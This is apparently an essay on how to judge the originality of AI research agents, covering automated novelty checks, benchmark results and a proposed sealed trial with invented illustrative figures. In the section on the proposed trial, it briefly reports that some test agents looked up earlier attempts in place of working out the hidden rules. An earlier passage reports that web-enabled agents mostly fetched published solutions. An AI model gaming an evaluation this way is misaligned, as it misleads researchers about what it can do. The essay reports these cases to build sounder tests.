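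In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas without knowing their source. One idea in each pair came from a top-rated conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced the other in a single attempt, given only the name of a research area. The professor found the human idea more novel in all 30 pairs and considered none of the AI ideas novel.

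The results differ largely because the studies compared different ideas. Si and colleagues set average human ideas against selected AI ones, and Sternlicht and colleagues set some of the best human ideas of the year against an older model's first drafts. Neither study shows who would come out ahead if both sides had the same chance to discard and revise. (When Chen and colleagues collected human ideas on alignment failures, AI judges rated them slightly more original than the agents' ideas.)

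### The dispute over an enzyme system

An expert who knows every published paper still can't rule out that someone made the same discovery earlier and didn't publish it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

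Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

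Both sides could be telling the truth, since two groups can independently find the same enzyme system in a DNA database. In that case the discovery would be new to the agents but not historically creative in Boden's sense, and no search of published papers could have revealed this.

Anthropic's answer addresses a leak of the Copenhagen team's work but not Mestre's suggestion about guidance, which matters more to whether AI can make discoveries by itself. If people told the agents roughly where to look, they had already made a large part of the discovery, much as Wen and colleagues contributed by choosing their agents' research directions. Outsiders would need a full record of the instructions to judge how much guidance there was.

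### Comparing ideas claim by claim

Experts can't review every idea from a research system that generates thousands, so most such systems include an automated novelty check. The check can mistakenly accept an already published idea or reject a new one. Its catch rate is the share of already published ideas that it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of new ideas that it rejects.

Most checks accept or reject a proposal as a whole. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, built one called ClaimNov that first divides the proposal into claims. In one of their examples, they took a paper on reinforcement learning whose method keeps training stable by limiting how unevenly an update changes the model's probabilities of taking different actions. They had Claude rewrite the paper as a new-looking proposal, with a different starting point and without the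 original names. ClaimNov then worked through five steps:

1. *Extraction.* A small language model lists the proposal's main claims, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. Here it found four.
2. *Retrieval.* For each claim, the program finds the most similar claims of the same type in a pool of earlier papers, with at most one from each paper.
3. *Rating.* The small model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). The original paper got a 4 on three of the four claims.
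4. *Combination.* The program turns the ratings for each claim into a novelty score.
5. *Verdict.* A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, matches and ratings, and decides whether any one paper already solves the same core problem in the same way.

Claude rejected the proposal and named the original paper. When the researchers removed that paper from the pool, Claude accepted the same proposal.

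In the fourth step, the program converts each rating *r* into a coverage value *e* = (*r* − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1. It then averages the values, giving each match half the weight of the one above it:

coverage = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).

For example, if a claim has three matches rated 4, 3 and 2, the values are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Coverage is 1.0625/1.75 = 0.61, so the claim's novelty is 0.39. Close matches count most, but several partial matches also lower the novelty score.

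The final verdict needs some judgement, because nearly all good research repeats something. Liu and colleagues tried a stricter version that rejected a proposal whenever an earlier paper had established its central claim. It caught every disguised paper but also rejected 57% of the ideas that were supposed to be new.

### Disguised papers, later discoveries and hybrids

Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov and seven existing checks on several kinds of proposal. For the first kind, they rewrote each of 95 recent conference papers in four ways, ranging from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring, to make 380 disguised proposals. The pool for each proposal contained the original paper and up to 19 related ones, and they repeated the test without the original.

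The second kind was 400 AI-generated ideas that researchers had "later realised". For each, a language model had found at least one of the idea's contributions in papers published afterwards and none in the earlier papers it read. The third was 100 hybrids, each combining a later-realised idea with a contribution from a known paper. A good check should accept the hybrids, since they still contain something new.

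The table compares ClaimNov with four of the others. CoI-Agent is another research system, and ARC's check only looks for shared words.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Same proposals rejected without the original in the pool | Later-realised ideas rejected | Hybrids accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 of 100 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
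| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |

Si and colleagues' check caught every copy because it rejected almost everything. Gupta and Pruthi report that it removed only about 1% of proposals in its original setting, where it used an older model and searched a public database. Here it used a newer model and a short list of closely related papers. The same procedure can evidently be far too lenient or far too strict, depending on the model and papers it uses.

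ClaimNov and CoI-Agent were the only checks that rejected most copies but few ideas that were later realised. After accounting for many proposals coming from the same source, there was no statistically significant difference between the two on these tests. ClaimNov did clearly better on hybrids. It was less good at identifying which part of a hybrid was old, and on its own it ranked the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 hybrids.

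### Repeats that nobody disguised

The researchers designed each disguised paper to keep all of its source's main contributions. When an AI system repeats earlier work by accident, the match is usually less complete. Liu and colleagues had a language model match some of their generated ideas to published papers that seemed to do the same thing. ClaimNov rejected only 72 of 407 matched ideas (18%).

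Some of those matches were wrong, so people checked a sample. They judged that 9 of 15 matched ideas had been done before, and a version of ClaimNov had rejected only one of those nine. They also checked 45 of the later-realised ideas and judged that 17 were not new. ClaimNov had accepted all 17. The samples are small and one person judged each idea, but the results suggest that ClaimNov is much better at catching rewritten papers than ideas that repeat earlier work in the ordinary way. The results also mean that many of the ideas in the false-alarm test were not novel.

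Copying is also harder to detect in a larger pool of papers. Of 40 of the most heavily disguised proposals, ClaimNov caught 35 when the pool held 20 papers and 28 when it held about 200. A real check has to search millions of papers. Gupta and Pruthi found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of deliberately copied ideas when given the source paper, but only 51% when it had to search for the source. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism service, found none of the 36 copied ideas it received.

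### How many accepted ideas would be copies

When few proposals are new, copies make up a larger share of what an imperfect novelty check accepts. Suppose a system produces 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are new and 950 repeat published work. If the check misses copies at the rate for disguised papers, 13 in 380, it accepts about 33 of the 950. It also accepts 98.5% of the new ideas, or about 49. Copies then make up 33 of the 82 accepted proposals, or about 40%.

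That is a great improvement on 95%, but someone who ran experiments on every accepted idea would still waste two in five. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| New ideas among 1,000 proposals | Catch rate | Copies accepted | New ideas accepted | Copies as a share of accepted ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% (disguised papers) | 33 | 49 | 40% |
| 50 | 18% (matched AI ideas) | 782 | 49 | 94% |
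| 760 | 97% (disguised papers) | 8 | 749 | 1% |

The second row probably understates the catch rate, since only about 60% of the matched ideas that people checked were real repeats. But even if all of ClaimNov's rejections were correct, its catch rate would be about 30%, and 93% of the accepted ideas would be copies. The last row uses Gupta and Pruthi's figure of 24% copied or heavily borrowed.

Nobody knows which row best describes current research agents. Gupta and Pruthi's experts rated only 2 of 50 documents (4%) as completely original, which is close to the 5% in the first two rows, but most of the others were not copies. The answer depends on how one distinguishes building on earlier work from repeating it.

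### AI ratings that differ from experts' ratings

ClaimNov checks only whether an earlier paper has already done the same thing. Many research systems simply have a language model rate how novel an idea is. Schopf and Färber (2026) tested this approach in *Is this Idea Novel?* using RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept only papers whose reviewers had largely agreed about novelty, and converted the reviewers' scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven language models then rated a test set of 277 ideas, given summaries of related papers.

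The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives all five ratings equal weight. None of the models identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers considered not novel. They mostly answered 3 or 4. The best models were off by 0.93 points on average, but a program that always answered 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

The models' reasons were much better than their ratings. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, but it did not weigh these points as the reviewers had. This may partly be because the reviewers had read full papers, while the models saw only short summaries of the ideas. The tested models are also no longer the strongest. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviewers of whole papers concentrate on technical validity and pay less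 attention to novelty than experts do.

### Small changes of wording

Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether AI judges are self-consistent. They asked six models which of two ideas was more novel. Some pairs contained two human ideas, one that conference reviewers had praised as original and one whose originality they had disputed. Others contained a praised human idea and one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

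One version of the instructions told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another version didn't mention reviewers and only asked which idea was novel. On pairs with an AI idea, leaving out the reviewers changed 56% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and lowered its accuracy by 53 percentage points, to below 50%, with undecided verdicts counted as wrong. On pairs of human ideas, the same change lowered its accuracy by only about 7 points, so a team that tested this judge only on human papers would have thought it fairly reliable.

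Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the AI ideas were less novel, and the professor's 30 comparisons support this. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

More reasoning and more reading did not reliably improve the models' judgements of novelty. Reducing reasoning effort often made little difference and sometimes improved them. When judging whether a single idea was novel, GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 with five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

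This instability also affects Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which agents could test only methods that Claude rated above 60 for surprise. With slightly different instructions, Claude might have let through different methods. Narrower questions seem less sensitive to wording. When Liu and colleagues reworded ClaimNov's final question in two ways, it raised 6 and 8 false alarms, compared with 6 originally.

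### New to the literature but still a recombination

A proposal to use a standard remedy for sycophancy on a chatbot for pharmacists would pass a perfect novelty check if nobody had done it before, even though any researcher in the field could have predicted it. Wen and colleagues' overlap density would probably pass too, since no known paper had combined its four signals. ClaimNov is meant to accept such ideas, which is sensible for deciding which experiments to run, but acceptance doesn't show that anyone has restructured a problem.

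Measuring an idea's distance from earlier papers does not solve this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, calculate novelty as

0.7 × (score for dissimilarity to related papers) + 0.3 × (a language model's estimate).

A person who sees an old problem in a new way will probably still describe the same problem and use the same data, so their proposal may look much like earlier work. Nonsense about an unusual subject may score well for novelty because it doesn't resemble any earlier work.

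Expert ratings also do not clearly distinguish a routine extension from a surprising connection between distant fields. On the RINoBench scale, an incremental update and a new combination of known approaches both count as "somewhat novel", so a middling score could describe either kind of work.

A claim-by-claim comparison can show which parts of an idea are already known, but not whether the way of joining them is also known. AI judges can easily confuse the two. In one of Sternlicht and colleagues' examples, a judge first agreed with human reviewers that an idea joining two concepts was novel. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although the papers showed only that the ingredients existed. Determining whether the combination was routine would require testing how easily other researchers could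 have predicted it, and a list of earlier papers doesn't contain that information.

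## A trial that separates new ideas from recombinations

You can test how predictable an idea was by giving the same sources to other people or programs and seeing whether they come up with it. The trial proposed here applies this test to an automated alignment researcher. Part one tests whether the agent's ideas are new, and part two tests whether anything like incubation helps when the agent is stuck. Nobody has run the whole trial, but most of its components come from published experiments.

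### A working criterion

In the trial, an idea is new if it adds a variable, constraint, measure or question that the available sources do not contain and that changes which solutions a solver can reach. Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts meets this criterion because it added a constraint that let him explain measurements classical physics could not. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses his case to ask whether some discoveries require a change in the space of possible explanations.

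Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered (PGR), which was then a new measure in alignment research. Claude agents later raised PGR with the EM posterior method, which does not meet the criterion because it applies a familiar statistical approach.

Experts can search the sources to check the first half of the criterion, that the element is absent from them. Testing the second half, that the element matters to solving the problem, requires an experiment in which some fresh agents get the sources plus one sentence stating the new element, and others get the sources plus an ordinary suggestion of the same length. If the element matters, the first group should solve the problem more often.

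In a similar experiment, *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models to stop revealing what they knew about 20 standard algorithms, then gave them problems that call for those algorithms. For 9 of the algorithms, no model succeeded without a hint, even with 128 attempts each. For Bellman–Ford, a method for finding shortest routes, a general hint about the approach raised one model's success rate from 0% to 84%. For Strassen's fast way of multiplying matrices, a general hint helped none of the models, while step-by-step instructions raised the best model's rate from 0% to 88%. The trial should use general hints, because step-by-step instructions already contain the solution.

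### Recombination in good human science

Much valuable human research is not new by this criterion. In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied combinations of earlier work by looking at which sources papers cite together. According to Zahn and colleagues' summary, most combinations are conventional, but unusual ones are especially common among the highest-impact papers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise points out that many discoveries join existing facts in a way no one had recognised.

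This is a good reason not to treat recombination as failure. The trial therefore scores how well an idea works separately from whether it is new, so a recombination can get full marks for how well it works.

Some unusual combinations also meet the criterion, because joining two things can reveal a relation found in neither source. When Poincaré realised that his transformations were those of non-Euclidean geometry, he could apply everything mathematicians knew about that geometry to his functions. But rarity alone is not enough, since two papers picked at random also make a rare combination, and it is usually worthless. Citation counts can also mislead, because a paper that joins two fields may get more citations simply by having two audiences.

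Experts in the trial should therefore sort ideas into three groups: familiar combinations, unusual combinations with no new element, and ideas with a new element. An agent that produced many successful unusual combinations would be a very useful researcher, even if it never produced an idea with a new element.

### Existing date-sealed tests

A date-sealed test gives a system only the information available before a discovery and checks whether the system can make that discovery. Results so far vary widely, partly because some tests reveal more of the answer than others.

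*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and solved later that year. Seven AI agents had three hours for each of 40 problems, and a proof counted only if two Lean checkers accepted it. Without web access, each agent solved between 0 and 7 problems. With the live web, they solved up to 27, but in 167 of 181 successful attempts the agent had fetched a page with a published solution. Access only to web pages from before the first solution appeared made no consistent difference.

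These low scores show how much a test can overstate discovery if it lets the AI search the web. They are not evidence that AI can't solve such problems, since AI systems originally found 27 of the 40 solutions.

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas instead of proofs. Models were given the earlier works that a paper cites and asked for five ideas, and other models judged whether each idea matched one of the paper's own. Across 643 papers in six fields, between 3.4% and 15.0% of a single model's ideas matched, depending on the model and field. When a system of four models reviewed and revised 20 ideas and kept five, 36.0% of those it kept matched. However, the system found at least one match for only 57.1% of papers, against 55.1% for the best single models, so it mostly found more versions of ideas that one model could already find.

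The result held on the 236 papers that appeared after every model's training cutoff, where the system's rate was 31.1% and the best single model's was 12.4%. But a paper's reference list is a strong hint about its idea, because its authors already had the idea when they wrote the list.

The test closest to alignment research is in Du and Chung (2026), *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of six agents the question and experimental setup from each of three recent machine-learning papers, without the findings or web access. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 14% to 21% for other research systems. One paper had asked whether an AI trained on a box-pushing game makes plans internally. The agents found most of the evidence for such plans but missed that the AI plans both forwards and backwards.

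Some of these papers may have been in the models' training data, and the agents did best on the oldest one, recovering 75.8% of its findings. Memorization can't fully explain this, because other systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2%. A bigger limitation is that the agents did not have to come up with the question. Under the working criterion, asking whether the game-playing AI makes plans may have been the most original part of the paper.

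### Part one: sealing the model and its sources

Later papers are easy to remove from a library but hard to remove from a model's weights. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably.

A more thorough method is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with a cutoff of 1930 and suggests testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter. It also repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Later knowledge can still leak into these models. The page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version of GPT-1900 had seen some later text, and *A Language Model from 1913*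 (2026) reports that GPT-1900 was trained to follow instructions using modern models' answers. These models also can't do alignment research, because their training text contains nothing about neural networks.

The trial should therefore use a recent model and even more recent discoveries. Claude Opus 4.6 can clearly carry out research, since it is the model behind the weak-to-strong agents. Its training data end in August 2025, according to Liu and colleagues. The organisers could cut off the literature at the end of that month and choose about 30 alignment findings first made public at least three months later. They should also follow Yao and colleagues' rule for mathematics and exclude any finding that another Claude model helped to produce.

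The model's training data have to end before the papers it is supposed to anticipate are published. *HindSight* (2026) cuts off its literature at June 2023 but uses a model whose training data run to December 2023. The paper calls the six months a safety margin, but the model may have been trained on half a year of the papers it was supposed to anticipate.

The agents should get all the alignment literature up to the seal, not a selection that points towards the answer. The problem they get should be broad, such as "find out why this safety training fails on new data", so they have to think of the specific question themselves.

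### The pairing baseline and the comparison

The agent's ideas need to beat those of a pairing baseline, a system that can only recombine existing methods. To build it, a program lists the methods in the sealed literature, much as ClaimNov extracts claims. Two hundred methods give 19,900 possible pairs. The model behind the agent then ranks the pairs by promise and writes up the best ones, using only what is in the two sources. The baseline gets as many experiments and as much computing time as the agent.

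The ranking matters because random pairs would be too easy to beat, and the agent should have to do better than the best familiar combinations.

The third set of ideas is the human findings published after the seal. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* describes how to make the comparison fair. It used a language model to turn each published paper into a short motivation and method, the same format the AI used for its own ideas.

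Experts then judge all three sets without knowing which is which. Before rating each idea, they name its new element, if there is one, and spend a fixed time looking for it in the sealed sources. The human ideas get the same scrutiny as the AI's, unlike in Gupta and Pruthi's study. The experts also say whether they recognise an idea from a published paper, and the main analysis leaves out their ratings of those ideas.

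Finally, a separate team tests a sample of ideas from each set, using models and data that nobody used to develop the ideas. The team scores each idea once, with no chance to revise it. The sample should include randomly chosen ideas as well as each side's favourites, because a side that makes many attempts may produce one very good idea even if its ideas aren't good in general.

If the agent's ideas contain new elements more often than the baseline's and they work, the agent is doing more than recombination. If its ideas work better but add nothing new, it is better at choosing and developing combinations. If experts see new elements that don't help fresh agents solve the problem, the ideas are probably just unusual.

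*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats rediscovery as evidence of competence but not of creativity. It prefers a test on an unsolved problem, with the question, the information, the system and any human help recorded before anyone knows the result. A sealed trial is still a useful first step, because people already know what a good answer looks like. The organisers could then repeat it with the newest model on an open problem. *Kosmos* (2025) provides a partial precedent, describing a research system that reproduced two findings that were unpublished or had appeared after its models' training data ended.

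### Part two: five ways to continue from one impasse

Part two needs agents that are stuck for a known reason. Suppose an agent has to train a strong model on a weak teacher's preferences between pairs of replies. The organisers have secretly made the teacher's mistakes depend on which reply comes first. An agent that thinks of checking the order can correct most of the mistakes and reach a PGR of 0.8. But after an hour, the agent receives a note that recommends removing the labels the teacher is unsure about, with results that show steady gains. This approach can reach a PGR of at most about 0.3.

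The organisers invent the hidden cause, so no agent can have read the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws to test whether AI can invent theories. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has tested agents in such worlds. In early runs, some of its agents tried to look at earlier attempts instead of working out the rules, so every run needs a workspace with no trace of earlier attempts.

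The misleading note also has a precedent. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) describes running each of six kinds of agent three times, once with no hint, once with a false hint and once with a true hint. In the proposed trial, half the runs on each problem should have no note, to compare fixation caused by the note with fixation the agents develop on their own.

When an agent's score has stopped improving for a set time, the organisers copy its entire state into five arms:

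- *Continued work:* the agent keeps its context and carries on.
- *Identical restart:* a new session begins with the original task description, without the note or any record of the first attempt.
- *Restart with a summary:* a new session begins with the task description and a short account of what failed.
- *Unrelated task:* the agent keeps its context, sorts a bibliography on another subject, and then returns to the problem.
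- *Offline consolidation:* a training program adjusts a small set of extra weights using the agent's records, and a new session begins with the original task description.

Each arm gets the same amount of computing after the split, including any it uses for sorting or training. Researchers who study people can't copy a stuck person, so they have to compare different people.

The continued-work arm needs particular care because agents often give up, and if they can stop early, any restart will look like a benefit of incubation. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, some models stopped after a few minutes of their three hours. When the harness made them resume, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0 solved problems to 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol from 2 to 7. Zhao and colleagues' small models also wrote less and less after repeated failures. Feedback from a checker kept them working and raised their success rates,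 but didn't lead them to any further algorithms.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A fresh random attempt | The identical restart beats continued work equally with and without the misleading note |
| Forgetting the wrong approach | The identical restart beats continued work mainly when there was a note, and a summary that mentions the wrong approach loses some of the gain |
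| Learning from failed attempts | The restart with a summary beats the identical restart |
| A shift of attention | The unrelated task beats continued work, although the old record is still in the context |
| Chance cues | The unrelated task helps only when its material happens to contain something relevant |
| Intermittent conscious work | The unrelated task helps only when the agent also writes about the main problem during it |
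| Unconscious work or replay | Offline consolidation beats both other restarts, and training on another agent's records does not help |

Earlier results suggest how some arms will perform. An identical restart made Gumaan's small model repeat its mistakes more often, so the identical-restart arm may do badly in runs without a note. Zahn and colleagues mostly found no benefit from extra training on connections between fields. They also report that a much larger model did worse with the same material in its context, so notes and training are not interchangeable.

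### A worked example

Suppose each arm has 400 stuck agents, and success means a PGR of at least 0.6 on new data. The results below are invented.

| Arm | Successes | Rate | Difference from continued work | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued work | 80 | 20% | – | – |
| Identical restart | 120 | 30% | +10 points | 2 to 18 |
| Restart with a summary | 140 | 35% | +15 points | 7 to 23 |
| Unrelated task | 88 | 22% | +2 points | −5 to 9 |
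| Offline consolidation | 128 | 32% | +12 points | 4 to 20 |

The ranges come from the standard error of a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with *n* runs each:

standard error = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

For the identical restart, the standard error is √[(0.16 + 0.21) / 400], or 3.0 points. The range extends 2.5 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96 because the trial makes four comparisons with continued work, and each one adds a chance of a false positive.

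In this example, all three restarts help and the unrelated task has no clear effect. Consolidation does about as well as an identical restart, so it shows no sign of anything like unconscious work. The summary seems to add 5 points over the identical restart, but the 95% range for that difference is −1 to 11, so it may add nothing.

To separate forgetting from a fresh random attempt, the organisers would compare the identical restart's gains with and without a note. If it gained 18 points with a note and 2 without, the difference would be 16 points, with a range of roughly 4 to 28, which would favour forgetting.

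The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* is

*n* = (2.5 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*².

Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 410 runs per arm. That rise is equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.30, close to the average effect for human incubation in Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis. Detecting the 5-point difference between the two restarts would take nearly 1,400 runs per arm, even as a single planned comparison.

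The organisers also need enough different problems. If the 400 runs per arm cover only 20 problems, and the true benefit of a restart varies between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the range for the identical restart widens to between −1 and 21 points. Using 40 problems with ten runs each would narrow the range more than doubling the number of runs on the same 20.

The 2,000 runs would cost $32,000 if each agent worked for four hours after the split and cost $4 an hour, as in the experiment on ten alignment failures. Getting the agents stuck and training the small models would cost extra.

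### How the trial could mislead

| Problem | Effect on the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has already seen the discovery | Makes the agent look more original | Use later findings, and compare versions with and without familiar names |
| One side picks its best idea from many | Makes that side look better | Also test ideas picked at random |
| Judges reward odd wording | Makes the agent look more original | Rewrite every idea plainly, and check the code |
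| The organisers choose sources or questions with the answer in mind | Makes the agent look more original | Use all the sealed literature and a broad problem |
| Experts find a known discovery obvious in hindsight | Makes rediscoveries look less original | Have experts search the sealed sources before rating |
| The sealed model is out of date | Understates what current agents can do | Repeat the trial with the newest model on an open problem |
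| A planted idea is easier to drop than a lifelong habit | Overstates the benefit of a restart | Report runs without a note separately |

Leaked knowledge can have a large effect on results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to pick which of two explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time when the researchers replaced them. Guessing would give 50%. The test used only five cases and one fairly small model, so the exact numbers mean little, and unfamiliar names can also make a problem harder in other ways. But if the trial had used only the original names, the model would have appeared to have an ability it may lack.

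However, newer training data do not always help. In *IdeaTaste*, two models whose training ended before 2026 matched human ideas from 2026 better than newer models did, with average scores of 3.10 and 1.68. The organisers should therefore measure the leak on their own problems by giving some agents the original names and others invented ones.
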